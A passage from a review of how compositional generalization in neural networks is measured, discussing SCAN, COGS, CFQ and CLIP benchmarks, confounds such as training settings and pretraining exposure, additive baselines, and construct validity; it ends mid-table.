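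*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* tested whether training on single atoms can replace training on combinations. Its tasks are chains of operations on text strings. The atoms are the operations and the ways of passing an intermediate result from one operation to another. The researchers first fine-tuned language models on worked solutions and then used reinforcement learning.

When one atom was missing from the second stage, the models became worse at new combinations that required it. Extra practice with that atom alone did not restore their performance, but adding combinations that used it did. Models that practised only combinations did as well on single operations as models that had practised those operations directly.

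The paper explains this with a proof that worked solutions can fail to determine which solutions are valid. Suppose the worked solutions for each problem cover only a share s of the valid ones. Then two accounts of which solutions are valid, one including the missing solutions and one excluding them, lead to exactly the same training data. The distance between the two accounts is 2(1 − s) on a scale from 0 to 2, so it is 1 when the training data show half of the valid solutions. Therefore, if an operation always appears in the same surroundings, a model can't learn from the data which part of the solution belongs to the operation and which to the surroundings.

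Reinforcement learning can supply the missing evidence, because the model produces solutions that were not in the training data and the reward separates the good ones from the bad. This works only if the model sometimes produces the relevant step by itself and solutions with the step succeed more often than those without it.

Whether the training data determine the right answer is harder to judge for a pretrained language model than for a network trained from scratch. Pretraining text contains many instructions to do one thing and then another, so the model may have learned how to combine two skills even if its latest training contained them only separately. When such a model fails after training only on separate skills, as in *When Skills Fail to Compose*, the missing combinations are a weaker explanation than they would be for a new network. How much weaker depends on what the pretraining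 data contained.

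## Reasons other than recombination for a low score

A low score on a compositional split points to a failure of recombination only if the model knew the units and the test held no other difficulty. On SCAN's jump split, it is doubtful that the model knows "jump" well enough, because the word appears in training only as a command by itself. Lake and Baroni repeated that command many times, but the repetitions give a network no evidence that "jump" behaves like "walk". In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) left out the repetitions because these did little to help.

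The "turn left" split has the same design and is much easier. Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, compared several networks on both:

| Network | "Turn left" held out | "Jump" held out |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent with attention | 59.1% | 12.5% |
| The same, but without access to its own previous action | 90.8% | 0.7% |
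| Syntactic Attention | 99.9% | 91.0% (median of 25 runs) |

Cutting off the previous action raised the score on "turn left" by more than 30 points but eliminated the little success the network had with "jump". Russin and colleagues designed Syntactic Attention, which translates each word without reference to its neighbours and uses the rest of the command only to decide which word to translate next. To handle a new verb, it then needs only that word's translation, which it can learn from the command consisting of the verb alone.

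The "jump" and "turn left" splits of SCAN have similar atom divergence, which Keysers and colleagues put at 0.08 and 0.07. Their training sets differ more in size, with 63% of SCAN's commands in the "jump" set and 94% in the "turn left" set. A control experiment by Patel and colleagues suggests that neither difference is the main cause of the low score on "jump". They changed only the meaning of "jump", so that it stood for the action WALK. The word still occurred only by itself in training, and the amount of data stayed the same, but a Transformer scored almost perfectly. The original networks had evidently lacked practice in producing JUMP as part of a longer sequence. This fits Lake and Baroni's explanation for "turn left", whose action LTURN is common in the outputs of other commands.

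### More verbs without more data

Apart from "turn", only "walk", "run" and "look" appear in combinations in the original training data. Patel and colleagues added invented verbs such as "swim" and "clap", each with its own action and the same grammar as the others. They dropped original commands to make room, so the training set never exceeded its initial size of 13,204. With 100 verbs, each had about 130 commands. "Jump" still occurred once, by itself, and the test set was still the original 7,706 commands. As the number of verbs increased, the accuracy of both a recurrent network and a Transformer rose until it was nearly perfect.

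The effect also appeared with other verbs and longer commands. When ten verbs were isolated instead of one, the best Transformer got 94.5% of 77,060 test commands right. When the only training example with "jump" was a longer command such as "jump twice", models scored close to zero with the original data and nearly perfectly once training included 100 other verbs.

The extra verbs help only if each occurs in enough commands. The models performed poorly when trained on data in which 10% of the verbs had 500 combined commands each, 30% had ten, and 60% had one. They performed well when the number of commands rose linearly or quadratically from verb to verb.

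Patel and colleagues looked for the cause in the embedding of "jump", the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. As they added verbs, this embedding moved closer to those of the other verbs by three measures of distance. A network that represents "jump" much like "walk" will probably treat the two alike. Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023) found the same pattern in *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*. On the axis along which the embeddings varied most, "jump" originally lay at −0.84 and the other three verbs between 0.02 and 0.75. After training on a set enlarged 20 times with new verbs, all four lay between 0.41 and 0.75.

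A fine-tuning experiment gives more direct evidence. Patel and colleagues first trained a Transformer on 50 verbs with 200 commands each, then continued on the original SCAN data. When they let the second stage change the whole network, it did very poorly on the jump test. When they froze everything except the embeddings and the output layer, it was nearly perfect. The frozen part must have contained rules that also work for a new verb, and the second stage only had to place "jump" among the verbs. Ordinary training on the original data apparently damages those rules.

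One objection is that adding verbs to the training data changes the task. A hundred interchangeable verbs give much stronger evidence than three that verbs are interchangeable, so the experiment no longer tests whether a network can extend a pattern from three verbs to a fourth. Patel and colleagues reply that "jump" still appears only on its own in training and the test is unchanged, so the test combinations are as new as before. They think methods that add commands combining "jump" with other words do spoil the test.

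The reply is right about the novelty of the test, and it refutes the strongest reading of the original result, that standard networks cannot apply learned rules to a new word. It does not refute the weaker reading, that standard networks need many more verbs than a person does. Patel and colleagues accept that specialised networks tend more strongly to generalise in this way.

COGS also supports this idea. Its training data contain 80 verbs, 40 common nouns and 20 proper nouns in combinations, which may be why Transformers do better with its isolated words than with "jump". When Patel and colleagues reduced the number of these words while keeping the training set at 2,500 sentences, accuracy fell.

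### Variety and quantity

Zhou and colleagues enlarged the training sets with invented units and trained Transformers from scratch for the same number of steps each time. GeoQuery's query split is a template split, and its question split is a conventional one.

| Training data | SCAN, jump | SCAN, around right | GeoQuery, query split | GeoQuery, question split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.5% | 19.9% | 42.4% | 64.5% |
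| Enlarged 2 times | 77.4% | 73.0% | 45.9% | 69.1% |
| Enlarged 20 times | 99.7% | 99.4% | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Enlarged 200 times | 99.9% | 99.0% | 45.7% | 65.5% |

The test in the around-right column, from *Rearranging the Familiar*, uses only common words, so rarity cannot explain the low score. But more variety raised accuracy from 20% to 99%.

To separate variety from quantity, Zhou and colleagues built a training set with the new units of the 20-fold set but only as many examples as the 2-fold set. Accuracy on around right was 96.1%, compared with 73.0% for the ordinary 2-fold set, so most of the gain came from variety. On GeoQuery's query split, the same change lowered accuracy from 45.9% to 43.6%. The extra data raised accuracy on GeoQuery only slightly, and almost as much on the conventional split as on the query split, so it may have helped with something other than recombination.

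Their explanation is that a network can fit its training data either by memorising examples or by learning rules, and that variety makes memorising harder. If so, repeating examples should lower accuracy. A training schedule that repeated individual examples more often did lower it, from 42.4% to 24.8% on GeoQuery's query split.

*Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* describes an experiment by Wold, Charpentier and Simon that puts a number on variety. They used a version of SCAN with eight verbs in which every command has two halves. In commands with "and", training shows one of the verbs, say "jump", only in the second half, whereas the test always has it in the first. In commands with "after", the two halves swap roles. The measure of variety is the entropy of the verbs in the half where training allows "jump":

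H = −Σ_v p(v) · log₂ p(v),

where p(v) is the share of verb v. If that half always contains "jump", H is 0. If all eight verbs are equally common there, H is 3, the maximum. A value of 2 can arise in different ways, for instance from four equally common verbs, or from all eight with "jump" taking about 63% and each of the others about 5%.

Accuracy rose with H for a recurrent network, a convolutional network and a Transformer. At H = 2, the Transformer scored close to 100% when all eight verbs were present in unequal shares, but only about 80% with four equally common verbs, so leaving verbs out lowered its accuracy more than making them rare. At H = 1, all three networks did poorly. Varying the number of different training commands between 3,000 and 6,000 made little difference to the Transformer, and larger networks did no better.

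A fourth network, designed to treat verbs as interchangeable, solved the task even at H = 0. So the low-entropy training data are enough for a learner that already treats verbs alike, and the standard networks fail because they have to learn this from the data. Wold and colleagues caution that the finding may not extend beyond this kind of test, and that researchers can rarely calculate this entropy for ordinary text.

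Adding examples does not always close the gap between scores on familiar and unseen combinations. In a follow-up to one of the tests in *COGITAO*, the gap remained with ten times as many samples. In many of the wrong answers, the model had applied a sequence of transformations from training instead of the one in the instruction. These errors are better evidence of failed recombination than the score alone, because an untrained or confused model would be unlikely to make them so often.

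### The form of the answer

A COGS answer has to match the reference symbol for symbol, even in features of the notation that don't affect meaning. In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts changed these features one at a time. They started with a Transformer that scored 81.3% on COGS overall but 0.0% on subjects such as "the cake on the table", 0.4% on deeply nested "that" clauses and 8.4% on deeply nested prepositional phrases.

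They first removed redundant symbols. COGS writes a variable as the letter x, an underscore and a number, each as a separate symbol. In the training outputs, a comma precedes x 44,846 times, but precedes "Emma", the commonest name, only 4,279 times. A network can therefore get into the habit of writing x where a name belongs. Deleting the x and the underscore leaves the meaning unchanged, and it raised the Transformer's accuracy on two lexical tests:

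| Test | Original notation | Without the x and underscore |
|---|---|---|
| A name seen as a subject becomes an object | 74.4% | 91.9% |
| A name seen only by itself becomes an object | 62.4% | 81.1% |

A recurrent network did not benefit on these two tests, so the effect depends on the model.

The next problem was length, because COGS numbers each variable by the position of its word, and the longer sentences that come with deeper nesting require numbers that never occur in training. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples into longer ones and renumbered the variables, which adds long outputs and high numbers but no deeper nesting. With up to 3,072 such additions, their networks did far better on nested clauses than any published model, so much of the earlier failure on deeper nesting had come from the need to write long outputs with unfamiliar numbers.

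The training data leave the answer open, which helps to explain why the Transformer failed on subjects such as "the cake on the table". The numbering also helps to explain the failure. Adding filler words and reordering sentences raised the Transformer's score on these subjects from zero to 20.5%.

Wu and colleagues built these changes into a new benchmark, also called ReCOGS, and replaced the position numbers with random ones. Exact match doesn't work with random numbers, so they introduced semantic exact match, which ignores the order of the clauses and accepts any consistent renaming of the variables. The answer "table(46) AND sturdy(46)" counts as equal to "table(1) AND sturdy(1)", but "table(46) AND sturdy(7)" does not, because it may refer to two different things.

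Models score lower on ReCOGS overall than on COGS. On sentences whose subject contains a phrase like "on the table", the recurrent network gets 13.4% and the Transformer 4.5%. When Wu and colleagues restored the position numbers, scores rose considerably. The old numbering had blocked some tests and made others artificially easy.

A reviewer of Wu and colleagues' paper worried that researchers might keep reformatting the answers until the scores look good. Wu and colleagues replied that reformatting does no harm as long as the new format has exactly the same meaning as the old one. A popular version of COGS without variables doesn't meet that condition. It represents "A zebra needs to walk" as "a zebra needs a zebra to walk", where the second zebra could be a different one. Drozdov and colleagues' language model scored 99.2% on this version, so its score doesn't show that it can keep track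 of which variables refer to the same thing.

Exact-match scoring lowers scores much less on CFQ. Keysers and colleagues counted the answers that were marked wrong but were equivalent to the reference, differing only in the order or repetition of clauses. On the first MCD split, these made up between 0.6% and 1.8% of the test set, depending on the network, while more than 60% of all answers were marked wrong.

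### How long to train, and with what settings

The Transformer in *ReCOGS* scored 81.3% on the original COGS, but the one that Kim and Linzen published with the dataset scored 35%. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, traced most of this gap to how the network was trained. Kim and Linzen had used early stopping, a standard method that checks the model on validation data at intervals and ends training when the result stops improving. Their validation data contained only familiar combinations, on which any reasonable model soon reaches nearly 100%, so training ended while accuracy on new combinations was still rising. Turning off early stopping in the original code, with no other change, raised the score from 35% to 65%.

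Kim and Linzen reached 63% on COGS by giving 100 examples of each test word instead of one, which took 39,500 training examples according to *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022). Longer training on the original set, which has one example of each word, worked as well, so a single example was more useful than it had seemed.

Csordás and colleagues then changed the scale of the embeddings. A Transformer adds a code for each word's position to the word's embedding, and if one is much larger, the other has little effect. With 50,000 training steps, accuracy on new combinations in COGS ranged from 62% to 80% depending on the scale, while accuracy on familiar ones stayed at 100%. The best version reached 81% with a fixed learning rate and one other setting switched off.

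The third change was to encode the distance between words instead of each word's absolute position. With absolute positions, a network tends to learn the positions where outputs end, and then stops too early when the output should be longer. The table gives the best result for each test. PCFG is a dataset of operations on lists, such as reversing or copying them.

| Test | Earlier score | Csordás and colleagues |
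|---|---|---|
| COGS | 35% | 81% |
| PCFG, new combinations | 72% | 96% |
| PCFG, longer sequences | 50% | 85% |
| SCAN, training on up to 26 actions | 0% | 100% |
| CFQ, split by query length | about 66% | 81% |
| CFQ, MCD splits | 19% | 20% |

On PCFG, longer training alone accounts for much of the gain. Training an ordinary Transformer for about 237 passes through the data instead of 25 raised its score on new combinations from 72% to 87%.

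SCAN's length split helps to separate the difficulty of long outputs from that of new combinations. With training outputs limited to the usual 22 actions, the improved Transformers got only 20% of the test right. Csordás and colleagues point out that 80% of that test consists of combinations missing from training, so the networks may have solved just the other 20%. Raising the limit to 26 actions brings the missing combinations into training, and the best network then got everything right, although the test outputs were still longer than any in training.

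The changes that greatly raised scores on COGS and PCFG added only about one point on the MCD splits of CFQ. Csordás and colleagues kept the settings of Keysers and colleagues for CFQ, so other settings might do better. Still, the small gain makes the original failure on the MCD splits look much less like an accident of training. On COGS, the improvement was confined to the lexical tests. In the comparison in *ReCOGS*, the model of Csordás and colleagues averaged 95% on the lexical tests and zero on all three structural ones.

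### Which data to tune on

Researchers disagree about which data to use when choosing settings such as the learning rate and the length of training. Keysers and colleagues recommend a random split, because tuning on data that resembles the test set leaks information about the test into the settings. A score obtained after such tuning shows that an architecture can be made to generalise in one particular way, but not how well a finished model performs on combinations that nobody anticipated.

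Csordás and colleagues argue that validation data from a random split cannot be used to choose between models. On COGS, models that scored 62% and 80% on new combinations both scored 100% on familiar ones, so validation data with only familiar combinations could not show which was better. They want every benchmark to include validation data with new combinations, ideally easier than those in the test set, so that a model tuned too closely to the validation data would still fail the test. Without such data, they expect researchers to end up trying out ideas on the test set.

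Even with such data, the measure used to select a model matters. Training minimises the loss, which is higher the less probability a model gave to the correct output. On CFQ's first MCD split, loss and accuracy on new combinations rose together, because the loss on wrong answers grew by more than the loss on right answers shrank. Selecting the model with the lowest loss would have meant choosing one of the less accurate ones.

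Many researchers have used a little of the test data for tuning. *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize* (2021) tunes on a small sample of the COGS test, then retrains the chosen models with different random seeds before the final test. With a recurrent network, its proposed method scored at most 36.8%, compared with 34.5% for ordinary training in the same experiments. The published baseline, Kim and Linzen's recurrent network, had scored 16%. The difference between the two baselines is about eight times the new method's gain over ordinary training, so comparing the method with the published baseline would have greatly exaggerated its benefit for recurrent networks.

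*Simple and effective data augmentation for compositional generalization* (2024) follows Csordás and colleagues in not using early stopping for COGS, SCAN and GeoQuery. It also samples validation data from these datasets' test sets, but only to choose between two learning rates, so little information about the test sets can leak.

Tuning on test-like data tends to raise the score, which makes a high score less convincing and a low score more so. Lake and Baroni tried 180 network configurations, five times each, and also reported the best one for each experiment. On the jump split, the best scored only 1.2%, so an unlucky choice among those configurations can't explain the failure. That explanation can't be ruled out in the same way for Kim and Linzen's 35%, because they selected their model on familiar combinations. For a high score, the strict procedure of Keysers and colleagues is more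 convincing.

Validation data can also be harder than usual without coming from the test distribution. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) describes three options: data from the training distribution, a harder subset of that data, and data that overlap with the test distribution. The harder subset doesn't leak information about the test distribution, and it may still show differences between models when ordinary data from the training distribution no longer do.

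For images, how models are selected may matter less. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* selected models on a tenth of the training data, which contains only familiar combinations. Selection measures designed for new combinations did no better.

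## Reasons other than recombination for a high score

A train-test split doesn't control what is in a model's pretraining data. COGS keeps "hedgehog" out of the object position in its training sentences, but T5 was pretrained on a trillion tokens of web text, which almost certainly include sentences about people seeing, feeding or liking hedgehogs. T5-base's score of about 83% on COGS could therefore come from recombination, from exposure to such sentences in pretraining, or from both.

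Kim, Linzen and Smolensky raised this problem in 2022 and compared it to the wug test, a well-known experiment with children. A child hears "This is a wug" and then has to complete "There are two …". The answer "wugs" is evidence that the child has a rule for plurals, because the child has never heard the word before. If the test used "slug" instead, the child could simply remember having heard "slugs". Words like "hedgehog" and "jump" raise the same problem for a pretrained model, which may have seen them during pretraining in the combinations that the split keeps out of the training set.

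### Replacing the words

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky replaced the held-out words of COGS in both the sentences and the logical forms. In one version, each word became an invented string such as "bahufowu" or "dvalcxw". They searched C4, the web corpus used for T5's pretraining, to make sure it did not contain the strings. In the other version, each word became a new entry in T5's vocabulary, with an embedding that pretraining had not adjusted. They fine-tuned T5-base five times on each version and checked that it learned the exposure examples perfectly.

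Another test uses the held-out words in their familiar role. After training on "The bahufowu ate the cake", the model has to translate "The bahufowu ate the donut". This test measures how hard the word is to handle without a new combination.

| Held-out words | All COGS tests | New role (lexical tests) | Familiar role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English words | 83.3% | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| Invented strings (four kinds) | 64.2–69.2% | 74.0–79.8% | 69.9–78.3% |
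| New embeddings with random starting values | 32.3% | 36.8% | 79.3% |
| New embeddings set to the average of the existing ones | 6.0% | 7.0% | 37.9% |

Invented strings lowered the overall score by 14 to 19 points. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky take this as the amount by which earlier studies had overestimated T5. But strange strings may be hard to process in any position, and the last two columns support this explanation, since T5 handled invented strings at least as well in the new role as in the familiar one. Real words evidently made the test easier, most likely because T5 knew the atoms better. There is little sign that it depended on having seen the compounds.

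The results for new embeddings are different. With random starting values, accuracy fell from 79.3% in the familiar role to 36.8% in the new one. The word is equally strange in both tests, so that can't explain the gap. An inability to write the new symbols doesn't explain it either, since about 97% of T5's answers on the lexical tests contained at least one.

An untrained embedding may hurt a pretrained model more than one without pretraining. With new embeddings, the smallest T5 scored 74.9% without pretraining and 27.9% after full pretraining. Without pretraining, every embedding starts with random values, so a held-out word starts out like any other. After pretraining, the network can already use the other words' embeddings, and one example may not be enough to learn a usable embedding for a new word.

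The amount of pretraining does not neatly explain this. Versions pretrained on between one million and one billion tokens of Wikipedia scored from 51.6% to 78.7%, with no steady trend, and all had a gap of less than nine points between familiar and new roles. The full T5, which was pretrained on a different and far larger corpus, had a gap of 48 points.

The two controls differ because T5's tokeniser splits "bahufowu" into pieces whose embeddings were already trained on many other words, while a new embedding has no such earlier training. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky therefore recommend choosing the control to suit the question. Invented strings resemble the unfamiliar names that users type and the nonsense words used in experiments with people. New embeddings are a stricter test of whether a model applies a rule to any symbol. T5's scores differed between rows of the table, whereas a model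 with such a rule would have scored about the same in all of them.

One could also argue that pretraining doesn't matter here, because T5 never saw COGS's logical forms before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning data still keep "hedgehog" out of the object position. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky reply that this setup measures whether a model can adapt to a new task when some words change their distribution. The original tests instead measure whether understanding "X saw Y" is enough to understand "Y saw X", without evidence from elsewhere that the words can change places.

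Exposure probably doesn't fully explain T5's success, though, since Orhan found that pretraining only on non-English text also significantly improved results on COGS. Exposure also doesn't guarantee success, because web text contains many subjects like "the cake on the table", yet the scores for the original words imply only about 5% on the three structural tests.

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, extended the experiment with invented strings to SCAN's "turn left" split and to two splits of GeoQuery, the standard one and the TMCD split. The pretrained models, T5 and BART, again lost much of their accuracy, and the models trained from scratch did not. This confirms that the loss depends on pretraining but doesn't explain why, because before training a model built from scratch has seen neither "bahufowu" nor "turn". Sun and colleagues also found that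 replacing the words changed which models scored higher, so exposure can distort comparisons between models as well as raise scores.

### Pairings that CLIP may have met

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for captions. Training gives an image and its caption similar embeddings, so that a user can search for pictures with words. A common test of composition is binding, which means matching each attribute to the right object. For a picture of a red cube and a blue ball, the model has to score "a red cube and a blue ball" above "a blue cube and a red ball". The two captions contain the same words and differ only in which color goes with which object.

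CLIP is weak at pairing attributes with the right objects, and researchers have tried to improve it by further training. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that the image and caption embeddings each contain the correct pairings, but that comparing them loses this information. It also reports that training a simple linear transformation on captions with swapped attributes improves results on several benchmarks. Many such methods use COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. In a comparison in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026), the best models had all been trained on COCO. They averaged 56–58% across compositional benchmarks, compared with 52% for the original CLIP. Several of those benchmarks take their images from COCO or a similar collection, Visual Genome, so the gain could partly come from adapting to the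 source of the images.

In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* (2026), Peng, Uselis and colleagues tested whether the higher scores come from new pairings or familiar ones. They first built an artificial dataset so that they knew exactly which pairings of attribute and object the models had trained on. They divided the test into three parts, with pairings that were all familiar, partly new or all new. All nine versions of CLIP in the study were most accurate on the all-familiar part and least accurate on the all-new part.

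Nobody has such a record for real benchmarks. Peng and colleagues used COCO as a stand-in for the data used in further training and checked which pairings in the test captions also occur in COCO captions. On the attribute test of the ARO benchmark, 79.8% of the correct captions overlapped with COCO, compared with only 41.8% of the wrong captions, which have the attributes swapped. This is expected, since real photographs show green grass and grey elephants far more often than grey grass and green elephants.

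The difference allows a model to score well without looking at the image. Suppose it always picks the caption that overlaps with COCO and guesses when both or neither do. Treating overlap as a simple yes or no for each caption, its accuracy is

½ + (0.798 − 0.418) / 2 = 0.69,

where guessing alone would give 0.50. Other parts of ARO have an even simpler weakness. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) describes two of its tests in which the wrong captions are ungrammatical shuffles of the right ones, so that a model can reject them from the text alone.

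To remove the advantage of familiar captions, Peng and colleagues looked only at test items where either all the pairings occur in COCO or none do. The ranking of the methods changed. Accuracy was also lower on new pairings than on familiar ones in two other benchmarks, BiVLC and VisMin, although the results were noisier. Only 1.2% of the ARO items have no overlap with COCO, so the scores on them are less certain. Pairings absent from COCO may also have occurred in CLIP's much larger original training data, so some may not have been new to the model.

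Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, searched the pretraining data itself and got a much more favourable result. They used CLIP models with available training sets of 3 million to 400 million images. They listed 945 kinds of object and counted an object as present in a training example if the caption named it and an image-tagging program found it. They then took two standard sets of captioned photographs and kept the items whose objects each occurred in training but never all together.

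When the models searched for images by caption, they did about as well on unseen combinations as on familiar ones. When they searched for captions by image, the gap was somewhat larger, but accuracy was still high. Performance tracked the geometric mean of the individual objects' frequencies. If one object occurs 10,000 times and the other 100 times, this mean is 1,000, so a rare object lowers it sharply.

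The two studies test different things. To find a picture of a dog and an umbrella, a model only has to detect both objects. Wiedemer and colleagues describe a simple search engine that could do this by looking for one object and then filtering for the other, without recording which attribute goes with which object. They expect that performance may be less predictable when a model has to bind several attributes to several objects. The filter they apply to the test set also leaves in some familiar material, because it counts an item with three objects as new even if each pair of them occurred together in training.

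A third comparison, *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), controlled which kinds of object appeared in which visual styles, such as quick line drawings, in CLIP's training data. CLIP could recognise familiar objects only weakly in styles that training had not paired them with, and it still did worse than models trained on those exact combinations.

### Simple models that do well on SCAN

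A model can also score well on truly new combinations because the task requires little. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues studied this for SCAN in *Jump to better conclusions*. Each action in SCAN's output depends on the command and on how far the model has got, and hardly at all on which actions it has already written. A network with attention can therefore step through the command, translating and counting as it goes.

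To check this, they removed the connections that feed a recurrent network's previous output back into it. They then reversed the dataset to make NACS, in which the model receives the actions and can write any command that produces them. For instance, four left turns can be "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice". After writing "turn opposite left", the model has to add "twice", but after "turn around left" it has to stop, so the correct next step depends on what it has already written.

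| Network and dataset | Random split | Length | "Turn left" held out | "Jump" held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, SCAN | 100.0% | 18.1% | 59.1% | 12.5% |
| Without its previous output, SCAN | 100.0% | 17.8% | 90.8% | 0.7% |
| Intact, NACS | 99.8% | 17.2% | 55.9% | 0.0% |
| Without its previous output, NACS | 51.2% | 2.0% | 16.9% | 0.0% |

On the random split, the simpler network matched the intact one on SCAN but got about half of the NACS test wrong. Bastings and colleagues conclude that a high score on SCAN does not necessarily show that a network generalises well.

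The conclusion is fair as a warning about other tasks, but it is less clear that the simpler network did anything wrong on SCAN, where translating phrase by phrase is close to the rule that generated the data. Its low scores on NACS are also weak evidence about recombination, because it couldn't do the task even with familiar combinations. The intact network's results are more informative, because it had mastered NACS on the random split but got every "jump" command wrong.

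Adding 32 longer "jump" commands to the training data raised the intact network's score to 99.6% on SCAN's jump test, but only to 42.0% on the NACS version. In French-to-English translation, where the choice of a word depends on the words before it, removing the previous output from the network's input lowered the score for overlap with reference translations from 37.5 to 35.9. The simple strategy does lower performance on a realistic task, though much less than on NACS.

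### Adding up the effects of single atoms

If the parts of a task hardly affect each other, a formula that uses no information about combinations can do well on new ones. A clear example comes from biology, where researchers switch genes on or off in cells and measure how the activity of all the other genes changes. With thousands of genes, they can't test every pair, so they want a model that predicts the effect of changing two genes from data on single-gene changes and some other pairs. Here the single changes are the atoms and the pairs are the compounds.

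The additive baseline predicts

y_ab = y₀ + (y_a − y₀) + (y_b − y₀),

where y₀ is a gene's normal activity and y_a and y_b are its activity after each single change. If the normal level is 5, change a raises it to 7 and change b lowers it to 4, the prediction for both together is 6. The formula uses no data on pairs. *scDFM* (2026) compares its model with this baseline and with an even simpler one, which predicts that nothing changes.

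In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025), Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared seven deep-learning models with such formulas. Five were foundation models, pretrained on large collections of single-cell data. None did better than the baselines. In the experiment with double changes, which covers 124 pairs of genes, the researchers found that a gene's activity clearly departed from the sum in 5,035 of about 124,000 possible cases, or about 4%. Smaller departures may have been lost in the noise, but a model that only adds will be nearly right most of the time. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) gives the same explanation for the baseline's strength.

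Later results are mixed. *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (2026) tested several models on unseen pairs from two datasets. GEARS, a network that uses known relations between genes, never beat the additive baseline in 75 evaluations on the first dataset or on any of the 44 pairs in the second. CPA, another network, beat the baseline on 29 of those 44 pairs. On the first dataset, a linear regression was the most successful model and won 60 of the 75 evaluations. No neural network consistently beat the baseline. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers the question still open, because foundation models do better on newer benchmarks that use other measures of success.

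The most recent evidence is more favourable. *OCCAM* (2026) describes a model that beat the sum of single effects on 111 held-out pairs. Its predictions correlated better with the measured changes than the sum did, by 0.013 for pairs whose effects nearly add up and by 0.026 for pairs whose effects don't. A model that had learned something about interactions would be expected to show this pattern. But the pairs in the second group were chosen because the sum fits them badly, which favours any alternative to the sum. The researchers therefore treat the result on all pairs as the important check.

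Beating an additive baseline matters only when the test is meant to measure how well a model predicts interactions between units. If the units' effects add, a model that sums them has generalised correctly. The baseline shows how much of a score can be achieved by addition alone.

For images and captions, Zhou and Xiang (2026), in *Can the Parts Fool the Test?*, designed a test on which addition is worthless. They take two images, u₁ and u₂, with their captions, v₁ and v₂, and keep them only if each caption is wrong for the other image. The model passes if its scores s for the correct pairs add up to more than its scores for the swapped pairs:

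s(u₁, v₁) + s(u₂, v₂) > s(u₁, v₂) + s(u₂, v₁).

Suppose a test item has two images and two captions, and each caption is correct for one image and wrong for the other. A model that rates the image and the caption separately and adds the two ratings then gets the same total for the correct pairings as for the incorrect ones, whatever the ratings are. A preference for familiar captions, like the one that yields 69% on ARO, therefore doesn't raise the score.

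Zhou and Xiang tested CLIP on COCO photographs in which both objects were always present and only the stated relation could be wrong. CLIP scored close to the chance level of 50% at telling left from right, and 76% on relative size. The test still leaves room for shortcuts, because a model may have learned that certain captions tend to go with certain kinds of scene.

### Controls for language models

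Invented atoms are the easiest control to apply to a current language model, since they require changing only the prompt or the training examples. New embeddings require access to the model's internal values, which developers of closed models don't give. The experiments with COGS show that the same invented words also need a test in their familiar role, because otherwise researchers can't tell a failure of recombination from trouble with odd strings.

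Replacing words with invented ones also leaves the structure unchanged. SCAN, COGS and CFQ have been public for years, and a model trained on descriptions of them or on the data files could recognise "bahufowu twice and walk" as a SCAN command. The invented word hides the meaning of "jump", but "twice" still has its usual effect. To test new structures, the researcher would have to invent the rules too.

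When the pretraining data are public, researchers can search them for the test compounds. *CREPE* (2023) did this for models of images and text, with separate tests for three pretraining collections. Each test distinguishes compounds that occur in the collection, compounds that don't, and atoms that don't. A search can miss compounds, however. Looking for an invented string in C4 is simple, but finding every sentence in which a hedgehog is the object of a verb requires a parser, and finding every text that expresses the same combination in other words is harder still. Outsiders cannot search the training data of most leading language models.

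Data created after a model's training ended cannot have been in the training data, which rules out memorised answers to the test items. The combinations may still be old, since most of the word pairs in next week's newspapers have appeared in print many times before. To find new compounds in new text, the researcher still has to check that they are absent from older text, or choose cases that involve something that did not exist earlier, such as a newly named product.

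When none of these controls is possible, comparing scores on compositional and random splits of the same data provides an indirect check. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* makes this comparison and acknowledges that its pretrained models may have met some of the test combinations. The models did much better on the random split, so any earlier exposure did not make the new combinations as easy as the familiar ones. Equal scores would not have shown whether the models had recombined the parts or memorized the combinations.

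## Whether different splits, datasets and training runs agree

Even when a model has learned the atoms and the test compounds were absent from its training data, its score comes from one split of one dataset, and often from one training run. Another split might lead to the opposite conclusion. Psychologists have long had this problem with traits they can't measure directly, such as personality. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning whether it measures the trait or ability it is named for. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to language model benchmarks.

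*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that go back to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. Tests of the same ability should give correlated results (convergent validity). They should also correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

For compositional splits, Sun and colleagues measured concurrence, the degree to which two test sets rank the same models in the same order. They used a rank correlation called Kendall's tau:

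τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

C is the number of pairs of models that come in the same order on both test sets, and D is the number that come in opposite orders. As *Don't Pass@k* (2025) explains, τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and 0 if there is no association. Four of the models in the study illustrate the calculation:

| Model | GeoQuery, TMCD split | SCAN, third MCD split |
|---|---|---|
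| T5 | 54.1% | 11.1% |
| BART | 48.2% | 1.2% |
| Transformer from scratch | 37.9% | 0.7% |
| Recurrent network | 35.8% | 8.7% |

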